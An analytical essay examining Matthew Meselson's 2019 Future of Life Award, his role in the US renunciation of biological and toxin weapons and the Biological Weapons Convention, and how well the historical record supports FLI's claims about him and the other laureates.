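# Matthew Meselson's 2019 Future of Life Award and its use as a precedent for AI

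## What is the Future of Life Award, and why did Meselson receive it?

The Future of Life Award is a $50,000 prize that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives to people who did a great deal to protect humanity and received little reward for it at the time. FLI is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, chiefly from artificial intelligence (AI). Its five founders, including the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, set it up in 2014. The first two awards went to the families of Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, Soviet officers whom FLI credits with preventing nuclear war. On 9 April 2019, FLI gave the third to Matthew Meselson, an 88-year-old Harvard biologist, for his part in the international ban on biological weapons.

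Meselson first became known for an experiment he and Franklin Stahl published in 1958. They grew bacteria on a heavy form of nitrogen, switched them to a lighter form, and spun the DNA in a centrifuge to sort it by density. The results showed that each new DNA molecule has one strand from the old molecule and one new strand.

Meselson began working on arms control in 1963, when the new US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired six academics for the summer and assigned him to nuclear weapons. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *From DNA to Banning Biological Weapons With Matthew Meselson and Max Tegmark* (2019), he recalled telling his boss that he knew nothing about the subject and asking to look at chemical and biological weapons instead. On a tour of Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons laboratory in Maryland, he noticed a seven-storey building with false windows. His guide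 explained that it held a fermentor for making anthrax, and that biological weapons would save money because they were much cheaper than nuclear ones.

Meselson thought this was the best possible reason not to have them, because a country that already owns nuclear weapons gains nothing by pioneering a weapon of mass destruction that everyone else can afford. He also hated the idea of his own science being used for weapons, and he feared a war with no beginning and no armistice, in which a country could never know whether an enemy was attacking its crops or its people.

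A biological weapon is a living organism or virus that an attacker uses to cause disease in people, animals or crops. Toxin weapons are poisons of the kind that living things make, such as botulinum toxin. They are hard to classify as biological or chemical because a laboratory may be able to synthesise the same substance. By the late 1960s both superpowers had advanced biological weapons, according to *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009).

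The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but lets states develop and stockpile them. The United States had not ratified it when Meselson began his campaign. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological and toxin weapons. It had 182 member states at the time of the award. It has no system of routine inspections. The Belfer Center's *Matthew S. Meselson Honored with the 2019 Future of Life Award* (2019) wrongly states that the convention provides for verification. Meselson told the Future of Life Institute podcast that the convention has only a kind of challenge inspection, which no one has ever carried out.

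### The ceremony and the claims

FLI presented the prize on the eve of the 47th anniversary of the BWC's signing, at the keynote ceremony of the Conference on World Affairs, a public festival that the University of Colorado holds in Boulder each April. *Dr. Matthew Meselson Wins 2019 Future of Life Award* (Gronlund, 2019), FLI's official announcement, included tributes that FLI had collected. The former UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon said the world had banned biological weapons "thanks in significant part" to Meselson's work. Daniel Feakes, head of the unit that supports the BWC's members, called him "one of the key forefathers" of the treaty and praised a warning he gave in 2000 about hostile uses of biology. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, said that Meselson's efforts deserved wider acclaim and predicted that biological threats would be harder to control than nuclear weapons.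 Tegmark, FLI's president, said the ban was an inspiration for anyone who wants similar limits on AI.

The tributes are more careful about credit than they first sound. Ban and Feakes gave Meselson only part of the credit, while Rees praised his commitment without saying who brought about the convention. FLI's own language has been looser. Gronlund called him "a driving force" behind the convention, but FLI's nominations page said he "spearheaded" the ban.

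Gronlund made five main claims about his work on weapons:

- **The papers for Nixon.** Meselson wrote "The United States and the Geneva Protocol", a paper arguing for ratification. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser and a former Harvard colleague of Meselson's, passed it to Nixon, who renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and sent the Protocol back to the Senate.
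- **The toxin decision.** Some advisers wanted to give up natural toxins but keep the right to use artificial versions of the same substances. Meselson's paper "What Policy for Toxins" led Nixon to reject the distinction and give up all toxin weapons.
- **The treaty.** Meselson and his peers then pressed for an international agreement stronger than the Geneva Protocol, and the BWC came from their efforts.
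- **Sverdlovsk.** He solved the mystery of an anthrax outbreak in this Soviet city.
- **Agent Orange.** He ended the use of this herbicide, which US forces sprayed in Vietnam.

At least 66 people died in Sverdlovsk in 1979, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The Lasker Foundation's *Matthew Meselson a double life* describes how Meselson and a small team got into the city after the Soviet Union collapsed. His wife, Jeanne Guillemin, led interviews with relatives that placed many of the victims in a narrow zone south of a military facility. Weather records showed a wind from the north on 2 April 1979, and livestock had died in villages along the same line. Meselson argued that contaminated meat would not produce a pattern of deaths that followed the wind.

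But Gronlund was clear that the prize was above all for the work on biological weapons, so the main reasons for the award are the papers, the toxin decision and the treaty. About six weeks earlier, Meselson had told FLI's podcast that no one person could have done such things alone.

### How a prize for the past is supposed to work

Tallinn pays for the prize. Anyone can propose a candidate through a form that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls its Unsung Hero Search. According to FLI's *Future Of Life Award: Unsung Hero Search*, the nominator has up to 2,000 words to explain how the person saved thousands or millions of lives, or otherwise made the present dramatically better, and should attach evidence where possible. If FLI picks the candidate, the nominator gets $3,000. Researchers can also ask for a grant to investigate a possible laureate.

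The finder's fee makes sense because FLI is looking for people who prevented disasters, and the public often has nothing to notice when a disaster is prevented. FLI points out that the world knows about Arkhipov and Petrov only because a few journalists uncovered their stories.

FLI's stated aim is to do much more than thank the recipients. Gronlund described a precedent in which future generations reward people who act for their benefit. The fullest version is in the award's press release, which Harvard's Belfer Center reposted as *Matthew Meselson Receives Future of Life Award for Work to Ban Bioweapons*. In it, FLI says it wants to establish a "meme" that future generations eventually show their appreciation to those who did them a great favour, or to their "near and dear" if they have died. The provision for relatives matters because people can easily die before they are recognised. Arkhipov's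 daughter and grandson collected his prize 55 years after the act it honoured.

The award can only influence people who are making choices now, since a cheque in 2019 could not change what Meselson did in 1969. Suppose a government invites a microbiologist to join a secret weapons project. If she refuses and goes to the press, she may lose her career. Most of the people she protects are strangers, many of them unborn, and none of them can pay her. FLI would like her to see Meselson's award and conclude that somebody may pay her, or her children, in the 2070s.

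For that to work, she must have heard of the award. She must also believe that someone will still be giving out such rewards in fifty years and will trace the good outcome back to her.

The evidence on the first two points is not very encouraging. FLI's nominations page lists four newspapers and magazines that covered Arkhipov's award and three that covered Petrov's, but only Vox for Meselson's. As for continuity, FLI made an award every year from 2017 to 2024, and Dartmouth's *Laying the foundations for ethics and safety in computing and AI* (2025) reported on the 2024 ceremony. In August 2026, FLI's list of laureates still ended with 2024. Even an unbroken run would depend on one institute and one donor, and rewarding benefactors would become a real custom only if other people took it up.

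The money itself can hardly be a reason for the microbiologist to give up a career. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, $50,000 received in fifty years is worth about $11,400 today. With a 1 percent chance of winning, which is generous for a prize with about two dozen winners in its first eight years, the expected value is about $114.

The hope of being remembered well may be a stronger motive. Meselson seems to have thought it worth mentioning to President Nixon. When Nixon gave up toxin weapons, Meselson (1970) wrote to him that "generations from now, it may be seen as a crucial choice" for the species. But there is little sign that the laureates acted in order to be remembered well. Arkhipov's daughter Elena said at the London ceremony that her father thought he had simply done what he had to do (Future of Life Institute, *Future Of Life Award 2017*, 2017). Meselson's stated reasons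 for his own campaign concern cheap weapons, the misuse of biology and endless war.

FLI's staff now tend to describe the award differently. Eight of them explain its importance on the current award page, the Future of Life Institute's *Future of Life Award*, and none mentions the prospect of a reward as a reason to act. They talk about gratitude, hope and untold stories. Emilia Javorsky, for instance, writes that the laureates' examples show that one person can change the course of history. Setting an example is a more plausible way for a prize to affect people, since it can move someone who expects nothing in return. However, it requires more accurate history. A payment can work as an incentive even if the donor has the details wrong, but someone who copies an example needs to know what the laureate did and whether it made the difference.

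### Does Meselson meet the criteria?

In 2017, Tegmark said the prize was for a heroic act that greatly benefited humanity, done "despite personal risk" and without reward at the time, according to Mental Floss' *Russian Submarine Officer Who May Have Averted Nuclear War Will Be Awarded*. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) used the same words for Meselson in 2019. A year later, FLI's *Future Of Life Award 2020* said the prize was for people who take "exceptional measures" to safeguard humanity's future. The current page no longer mentions a heroic act or personal risk, and describes the laureates as people who made the present dramatically better "without having received much recognition at the time".

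Those two requirements fit Meselson rather badly, though they suit a submarine officer in a crisis. His campaign lasted years, and by his own account he was not isolated. Harvard people whom President Kennedy had appointed still held senior posts in Washington, so he "could knock on almost any door". One of them was McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, who had hired Meselson while a dean at Harvard. Kissinger used the same lunch room as Meselson. When Meselson wanted press coverage, the managing editor of the Washington Post wrote out the names of about 30 science journalists for him. He told the Future of Life Institute podcast that even the armed services had little liking for biological weapons, and that the people who told him he was wrong were mostly those who worked on the weapons.

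The Lasker Foundation notes that Meselson was on one of Nixon's "enemies lists", which is the best evidence that he faced personal risk. But the foundation mentions no resulting harm, and Kissinger kept passing Meselson's arguments to the president.

Meselson got credit for Nixon's decision, so whether he went unrewarded depends on what counts as a reward. The day after Nixon's announcement of 25 November 1969, the New York Times described him as a close friend and neighbour of Kissinger's, and Meselson (1969) wrote to Kissinger regretting any embarrassment from the paper's "dramatization". Three days later a New York congressman, McCarthy (1969), told him that he deserved "a large measure of the credit" for the decision. The Meselson Archive's index of his correspondence, *1969*, lists seven letters to him about the decision from the four days after it, and letters from eight US senators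 in the two weeks before. When a newspaper ran an article by Meselson in about 1971, its editors introduced him as a leader of the scientists who had helped to persuade Nixon.

Prizes took longer, but in 1978 he won the Leo Szilard Award of the Forum on Physics and Society for his research on biological and chemical weapons, as Davis reported in *Meselson Wins Physics Award For Research*. The American Society for Cell Biology later gave him its Public Service Award for nearly 40 years of campaigning, according to Mason in *Harbinger of danger*. In 2004 he received the Pauling Legacy Award and a biotechnology prize from New York University, which recognised both his genetics and his work against biological and chemical weapons, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Awards honor Meselson's work in molecular genetics* (2004). That year he also won a Lasker Award, among the most prestigious prizes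 in American medicine, and the Harvard Gazette's *Biologist honored for a lifetime of achievement* (2004) reported that it was partly for his work against these weapons. In 2018, a year before FLI's ceremony, friends and colleagues held a symposium in his honour at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Harvard Magazine's *A celebration of Matthew Meselson* (2018) described him as "a preeminent champion" of biological and chemical weapons control.

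So he passes the 2019 test of "no reward at the time" only if a reward means a prize and "at the time" means the early 1970s. He fits the later wording more easily, because "much recognition" is vague and most of the public had probably never heard of him. FLI relies on this obscurity when it writes that "very few people appreciate" what he prevented. That fairly describes his general fame, then and now, but it would be true of almost any scientist who advised a government, and people who knew the subject knew about his role.

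Meselson's peers had been honouring him for four decades before FLI did, which weakens the award as a precedent of the kind FLI had in mind. His Lasker Award came with $25,000, half of what FLI paid him fifteen years later. Arkhipov and Petrov, by contrast, died in relative anonymity, and without FLI their families might have received very little.

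## How much of the biological weapons ban was Meselson's doing?

Meselson helped persuade the United States to give up biological weapons, but by 1969 many other people and events were also pushing President Nixon to do so. Meselson's influence is easiest to see in a smaller decision on toxins that followed in February 1970. The treaty banning biological weapons began as a British proposal and needed Soviet as well as American agreement.

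### Six years of lobbying

Meselson thought his argument against cheap weapons of mass destruction was unanswerable, but it had almost no effect for several years after his 1963 visit to Fort Detrick. In a 2024 Statecraft interview, *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalled that the head of the arms control agency liked the idea and asked McGeorge Bundy at the White House to look into it. Bundy replied that he was too busy. Bundy also promised Meselson that he would keep biological weapons out of the war plans, according to the Future of Life Institute podcast, but the Army kept developing them.

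Senior officials took up the subject because the West German defence minister asked for authority to use the American chemical weapons on German soil. The request went straight to the secretaries of state and defense. Meselson thinks this is partly why people in Washington began to read his papers.

In 1966 Meselson and the biochemist John Edsall organised a petition to President Johnson, warning that the barriers to using chemical and biological weapons must not break down. More than 5,000 scientists signed it, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012). Johnson made no public reply and the policy stayed the same.

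Meselson had more success with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, where he testified behind closed doors on 30 April 1969. Its chairman, William Fulbright, opposed a planned missile defence system and suspected that the Soviet Union could get round it by attacking with disease. The senators knew very little about the subject. One asked whether an aerosol was something you bought in a can, and Fulbright asked whether the United States had joined the Geneva Protocol. Meselson told them that biological weapons were too unpredictable to be useful to a country with nuclear weapons. The committee later released a censored transcript, and several newspapers reported on it.

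By then he also had a way to reach Nixon. Soon after Nixon appointed Kissinger, Meselson ran into Kissinger, a former colleague, at Boston airport. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers. He also gave Kissinger *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a lethal organism from space, and says Kissinger told him it made a big impression on the president. The Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* dates his 13-page paper on the Geneva Protocol to September 1969. The government's review had started in May, so the paper cannot have prompted the review but could have influenced its outcome.

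Meselson's accounts differ on how far he relied on publicity. In 2019 he described deliberately trying to get articles into newspapers all over the country. In 2024 he told Statecraft that he had written mostly for private circulation and had never published a warning about biological weapons, because talking about them might give someone the idea. The documents fit the earlier account better. On one copy of the 1966 petition he wrote a note urging a journalist to write a piece. His *Bibliography* lists an article on chemical warfare in New Scientist in August 1969 and another article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in January 1970, after Nixon's decision. What he said in 2024 may therefore be literally true, but it leaves out his use of the press, which he had treated as an essential part of the plan.

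### What else was pushing Nixon?

Tucker and Mahan attribute the 1969 decision to international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors, several of which had little to do with Meselson.

In March 1968, nerve agent from an Army test at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah drifted off the range and killed thousands of sheep. The Army at first denied that it had tested anything. NBC broadcast a documentary about it and the wider weapons programme in February 1969, and Richard McCarthy, the congressman who later praised Meselson, began his own campaign after watching it. On 7 April the New York Times complained of an official policy of "deep silence" on these weapons, according to a chronology kept by CBW Events, a site that follows chemical and biological arms control. In July, the Wall Street Journal revealed that nerve agent had leaked at an American base on Okinawa. The Japanese government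 had not known there were any chemical weapons there. American forces were also using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, which brought criticism at home and abroad.

All of these scandals were about chemicals, but they hurt the biological programme because the Army and its critics treated chemical and biological weapons as a single subject, "CBW".

Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, asked Kissinger for a review on 30 April 1969, the same day that Meselson testified, so the testimony cannot have prompted the request. According to Wampler's guide to the declassified documents, *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001), Laird expected criticism of the weapons to grow and wanted the National Security Council to study them first. Kissinger ordered the study on 28 May.

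The US also faced pressure from abroad. On 10 July, Britain proposed a treaty banning only biological weapons, because it thought a ban that also covered chemical weapons would be much harder to agree. Charles Yost, the American representative at the United Nations, warned Kissinger that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the US position remained unsettled, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

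Nixon's science advisers then recommended that the country give up all offensive biological weapons and destroy its stocks. They argued that the weapons were unpredictable, hard to store and slow to take effect, so a nuclear power had little use for them. Meselson had been saying much the same for years, and he probably influenced the November decision most through this report. The extent of his influence is hard to measure because scientists looking at the same facts could easily have reached the same view without him.

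The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep the programme. But only their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, defended it at the National Security Council meeting on 18 November, and he did not press the point. Nixon told the meeting that "the public relations aspect is very important". The day after announcing the decision, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Johnson could never have achieved it. According to *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, Nixon was probably motivated by criticism over Vietnam and fear of a "poor man's atomic bomb". The second motive is close to the conclusion Meselson had reached at Fort Detrick.

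The scientists' campaign was clearly not sufficient for the decision, since Meselson had made the same argument under Johnson, with excellent contacts, and failed. Whether it was necessary is much less certain. Without Meselson there would still have been dead sheep, a worried defense secretary, a British draft and armed services that did not much want the weapons. A review would almost certainly have taken place, and it might well have ended the same way. He probably made complete renunciation easier to choose than a partial cut, by giving Kissinger and the Senate a well-prepared case when they were looking for one. Meselson seems to take a similar view. When Tegmark asked whether there had been a British Meselson, he said there were "numerous clones" on both sides of the Atlantic.

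### The toxin decision

Nixon's announcement did not mention toxins. When a journalist raised them at a briefing, Kissinger asked what toxins were, by Meselson's account. The American stock was small. Wampler lists 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of a toxin meant to incapacitate people, along with research samples. Kissinger ordered another review on 31 December 1969, and officials divided over three options:

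- **Keep all toxin weapons available.** The Joint Chiefs wanted the right to develop and stockpile toxins however they were made.
- **Allow only synthetic toxins.** Laird supported this compromise and Kissinger recommended it to Nixon.
- **Give up all toxin weapons.** The State Department, the arms control agency and Meselson wanted this.

This decision is a better test of individual influence than the November one because Nixon went against his national security adviser's recommendation. DuBridge, in *Memorandum From the President's Science Adviser (DuBridge)*, also favoured the compromise of allowing synthetic toxins. He thought it would satisfy most of Nixon's critics, since the Army would no longer need its biological production plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas. The United States could not yet make toxins chemically, so the compromise would only have preserved the option of doing so later.

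In *What Policy for Toxins?*, Meselson (1970) began with the military usefulness of toxins. Nerve agents act quickly and can penetrate the skin, so even the threat of them forces enemy troops into heavy protective suits. Many toxins act slowly, and because toxins do not penetrate the skin, a mask is enough protection. Toxins would therefore kill unprotected civilians in large numbers without doing much to slow an army. Toxins might eventually weigh far less than nerve agents for the same effect, but Meselson did not think this mattered much to a country already using thousands of tons of munitions a day in Vietnam.

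He then applied the cheap-weapon argument to toxins. No country seemed to have a working toxin weapon, he argued, and a successful American one would show poorer countries how to kill whole populations without nuclear weapons. A toxin programme would also require secret laboratories and a production plant that could make germs, which would give other governments reason to doubt that the United States had given up biological weapons.

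The last part of the paper was about Nixon's credibility. Meselson quoted a Washington Post editorial of 9 January, which argued that Nixon could "scarcely have renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism". Meselson wrote that if Nixon kept a toxin programme, he would lose the initiative he had gained and make people who would otherwise support him cynical.

Meselson says this part decided the matter. As he tells it, Nixon and Kissinger were in Key Biscayne, Florida, and could not find their copy of the paper. Kissinger tried to call Meselson, who was out at dinner, and then called a mutual friend, the Harvard chemist Paul Doty, who could not find his copy either. Late that evening Kissinger called Doty again to say that they had found the paper and that Nixon had decided to renounce all toxins because of it.

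The story is plausible. Meselson says Kissinger's copy has an assistant's markings all over it, so somebody at the White House read it closely. But Meselson was not on either call, and his versions of the story differ in some details. In 2019 he said Kissinger had told Doty on the telephone that the credibility section changed Nixon's mind. In 2024 he said Kissinger had later told him this directly. He also remembered the editorial as contrasting botulism with nerve gas, but it contrasted botulism with typhoid.

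Nixon could also have heard the argument without Meselson, because it came from a newspaper that the White House could read. Gerard Smith, the head of the arms control agency, warned that the other two options could be politically damaging because they would undermine the November announcement. The US Information Agency, which promoted America's image abroad, raised the same concern. Meselson may well have written the paper that settled the matter that night, but Statecraft goes too far in saying that Nixon ended toxin research "because of one man".

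The low stakes also help explain why a short paper could be so effective. The Joint Chiefs thought only the incapacitating toxin was worth developing, and Meselson recalls Kissinger saying that nobody cared about toxins anyway. An outsider would have found it much harder to overturn Kissinger's advice on a weapon the armed services valued.

### From American decision to treaty

Britain had submitted its draft treaty in Geneva more than four months before Nixon gave up biological weapons. Meselson told the Future of Life Institute podcast that the idea came from the British. He singled out Julian Perry Robinson, a University of Sussex scholar whom people consulted about chemical and biological weapons, and with whom he later founded a research programme.

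The American decisions made the treaty easier to get. Nixon endorsed the aims of the British draft in the same order that ended the US programme, and a government that was already destroying its own weapons had little to lose from a ban. The toxin decision removed a possible American objection to covering toxins in the treaty. But a ban without the Soviet Union would have been worth little, and Moscow insisted until 1971 that any treaty must also cover chemical weapons. FLI attributes the convention to the efforts of Meselson and his peers, which gives too little credit to the governments that proposed and negotiated it.

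### Did the ban work?

The United States mostly kept its word. The Defense Department drew up plans to destroy its stocks, including 220 pounds of anthrax, and to halve its spending on biological research. But in 1975 a Senate investigation found that the CIA had kept a small collection, including 100 grams of anthrax and some shellfish toxin, in violation of Nixon's orders.

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people at its height. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued after the treaty. Wampler suggests that the CIA's hidden stock was probably one reason the programme continued, because the stock fed Soviet suspicions that the Americans had never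 really stopped. This may be so, but it cannot explain the expansion, which began before the Senate made the CIA's stock public.

The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 showed how little the convention could do about a violation. American officials suspected an accident at a military plant, but no inspectors had the right to visit. Meselson was wrong about the cause at first. After interviewing Soviet health officials in Moscow in 1986, he concluded that their explanation, contaminated meat, was plausible. He changed his mind only after his team investigated in the city in 1992. Yeltsin had blamed the military shortly before they arrived, so the team did not solve the mystery alone, but it supplied valuable independent evidence that other scientists could check. The team could not collect that evidence until thirteen years after the outbreak, when the Soviet state had collapsed.

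Meselson still thinks a treaty without verification is worth having because it gives officials an argument against breaking it. He credits this reasoning to a Soviet diplomat who negotiated the later ban on chemical weapons. If officials from several ministries met to decide whether to start a secret biological weapons programme, none would have much reason to object unless there was a treaty. If there was one, the foreign ministry's official could ask what would happen if another country found out while the two were negotiating over something else. Their head of state would have lied to the other country's and might never be believed again.

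The Soviet programme shows that the argument can fail. Soviet leaders had a lot of diplomacy to protect in the 1970s but went ahead anyway, presumably because they expected to keep the programme secret. The threat of exposure should be a stronger deterrent to governments that are less confident of hiding a programme or only mildly interested in the weapons.

There may have been many governments of the latter kind. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) notes that biological weapons did not become widespread as many commentators had feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. Some of that credit must go to the weapons' defects, though. Meselson said the US Air Force disliked them because it could not calculate how many planes it would need. Other countries' officers presumably noticed the same problem. When asked whether the weapons would have spread more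 without the treaty, Meselson called it a very difficult question.

### The convention in 2026

In the 1990s, governments began negotiating a binding protocol to add verification to the ban, but the Bush administration rejected it in 2001, citing doubts that it could catch cheats and concern for biodefence research and commercial secrets. Meselson puts some of the blame on the American drug industry's trade association, which he says opposed factory visits without asking the companies. Roy Vagelos, then head of the drug company Merck, told him over lunch that Merck would welcome verification. That is one executive's opinion, and the United States had already withdrawn from the talks by then.

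Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, counts 189 parties to the convention, seven more than when Meselson received his award. In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, and by the end of its August 2026 session the group had formally or informally agreed on 93.5 percent of the text of its draft report. That figure overstates how close the group is to verification, because on that subject delegates were mostly settling what a further working group should discuss, and the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding". The agreed passages also remain provisional until every member accepts the whole report, and CBW Events reports that Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions.

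NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) adds that members remain deeply divided over export controls on biological materials and technology. The group has five working days left to finish, from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference that created the group, told delegates in August that he was optimistic but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

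## What do the other awards honour, and does the record support them?

The record supports FLI best on smallpox, fairly well on the ozone layer, and less well on nuclear war. The two Soviet officers FLI honoured first behaved well in frightening circumstances, but FLI claims more than the evidence shows about what would have happened without them.

### Arkhipov and the submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and aircraft were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Sargasso Sea. Vasili Arkhipov, its brigade's chief of staff, was on board. B-59 and three other submarines had sailed from the Arctic with one nuclear torpedo each. The captains had oral instructions to use it if an American attack holed the hull, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute at George Washington University that publishes declassified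 documents. The Americans did not know about the torpedoes. They were dropping small explosive charges as a signal to surface and had told Moscow about the procedure, but the Soviet captains say the message never reached them.

According to the Future of Life Institute, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire, but Arkhipov, "with the power of veto, said no" and so "single-handedly prevented nuclear war".

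Two detailed accounts support part of this, but they disagree about where it happened. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on B-59, remembered it happening under water. The batteries were almost flat, the temperature was 45 to 50°C, and men were fainting from the carbon dioxide. After about four hours of explosions, there was a much louder one. Savitsky, who could not reach Moscow, ordered an officer to prepare the nuclear torpedo and shouted that they would die but sink the Americans. Orlov says in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* that Savitsky then controlled his own anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

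Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, told a different story in a 2012 interview, which the National Security Archive (2022) summarises. In his version, B-59 had already surfaced. Savitsky came up to the conning tower at night, met searchlights and gunfire from aircraft, and thought war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, who was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

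Ketov was not on B-59, so he must have heard this from somebody else. Two more of the submarine's officers later confirmed that Savitsky gave the order, but neither they nor Orlov saw what happened on the tower.

Arkhipov made only one known public statement about the incident, a talk at a Moscow conference in 1997, after the captain, Savitsky, had died. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he said the submarine had not used its weapons because the searchlights had blinded Savitsky, who "physically could not give any orders". When Savitsky could see again, Arkhipov said, it was clear that the plane was firing past the boat. He added that a captain might have dived by instinct and never found out whether the plane had been shooting at him. But he mentioned no order to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and nothing he himself had done to stop one.

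His silence is only weak evidence against the story. He was giving the navy's official version, and he was furious that a 1995 newspaper article had made the incident public. He considered the article part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces. The commanders had kept quiet from the start. Their draft report of December 1962, which Arkhipov probably wrote, mentions no incident on B-59. But their silence also means the case for Arkhipov depends on what other men remembered more than thirty years later.

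The veto has even less support. Krepon (2010) described a vote in which two officers wanted to fire and Arkhipov did not, and warned that oral histories are only as reliable as people's memories. According to a 2022 press report on the National Security Archive's site, Svetlana Savranskaya, who directs the archive's Russian programmes, said that two other officers would have had to confirm an order to fire. If so, Maslennikov could have blocked the order too. Neither Orlov nor Ketov describes anyone refusing consent.

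The danger was real. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded that bad communications and failing equipment might have led the commanders to consider using nuclear torpedoes more than once. Arkhipov probably helped calm Savitsky, the captain, who was close to a terrible decision. But Orlov thought that Savitsky had largely calmed himself, and in Ketov's account the blocked stairway also helped.

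FLI also equates firing a nuclear torpedo with starting a nuclear war. President Kennedy would have had to decide how to respond to the loss of American ships. The Joint Chiefs were already recommending air strikes on Cuba and an invasion, so escalation would have been quite likely, but not certain. FLI's wording is close to the "sound bite" that Thomas Blanton, the archive's director, offered journalists in 2002. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* quoted him as saying "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world".

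### Petrov and the false alarm

There is much better evidence of what Stanislav Petrov did, but much less reason to think that it prevented a war. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was commanding a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from a new satellite system. The system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Petrov had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack, and he had no confirmation from radar. He told his commanders that it was a false alarm before he could know that it was.

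Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) concluded in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the satellite had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches. The satellite detected missiles by the infrared light of their exhaust. It viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, against the edge of the earth, so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from below. That night, close to the equinox, the sun, the missile field in Montana and the satellite lined up, so high clouds could reflect sunlight straight into the sensors. The computer counted new launches as different clouds caught the light.

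The Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2018* (2018) is worded a little more carefully than the Arkhipov announcement, and mostly says that Petrov "helped" to prevent a war. But it also says he received the award for averting nuclear war by "overriding" the warning system, and Tegmark called New York the city that Petrov had "saved from nuclear annihilation".

Petrov could not override the system. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces and one of the three scientists who explained the alarm, told Korducki (*The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, 2025) that a launch alert went automatically up the chain of command, to the air defence forces, the general staff and finally the national leadership, and that Petrov had no power to order a launch or stop one. "Nobody would've launched anything based on that information," Podvig said. Even if everyone had believed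 the alert, he explained, the leaders would at first have issued only a preliminary command, which made a later launch order possible, and would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before firing.

Podvig was less sure in 2000, when he wrote with Forden and Postol that the arrangements for authorising a launch were unclear and called the incident "all but disastrous". His later view deserves more weight because it rests on a detailed account of how the Soviet system worked. But it is about what the leaders planned to do, and they never had to follow the plan under a real attack warning.

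September 1983 was also a bad month for such a test, because Soviet fighters had just shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. In November, a NATO exercise called Able Archer alarmed Moscow enough that it put some nuclear forces on combat alert. The National Security Archive (2018) found no evidence that the Soviet Union was about to launch, which is some reassurance about how its leaders behaved when they were frightened.

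Petrov's report probably shortened a dangerous few minutes and lowered a risk that was already small. He deserves praise because he had to contradict a computer system his superiors were very proud of, and investigators later tried to blame him for the false alarm. At the award ceremony, the disarmament campaigner Beatrice Fihn sensibly concluded that "we cannot continue relying on luck and heroes".

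### Zhdanov, Foege and smallpox

The record best supports the 2020 award. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, argued at the World Health Assembly in 1958 that a united effort could eradicate smallpox within a decade. The assembly, which had turned down a similar proposal five years earlier, agreed, and Zhdanov persuaded his government to give 25 million doses of vaccine, according to the Future of Life Institute.

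William Foege, an American doctor, worked on the smallpox campaign in Africa for the US Centers for Disease Control. He developed a strategy of finding outbreaks and vaccinating the people around each case, which needed far less vaccine than trying to reach everybody. This works well for smallpox because the rash makes cases easy to find, the virus has no animal host, and the vaccine can still protect people who get it within a few days of exposure. West and Central Africa were free of the disease by 1970, and the last natural case anywhere was in Somalia in 1977.

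Zhdanov and Foege did not eradicate smallpox alone. The campaign that Zhdanov started was short of money for years, and the World Health Organization (WHO) had to relaunch it in 1967 under another American doctor, D. A. Henderson. FLI calls them "two of the heroes", which is fair. Axios' *The doctors who saved millions of lives by helping eradicate smallpox* (2020) went too far in calling them "the key figures".

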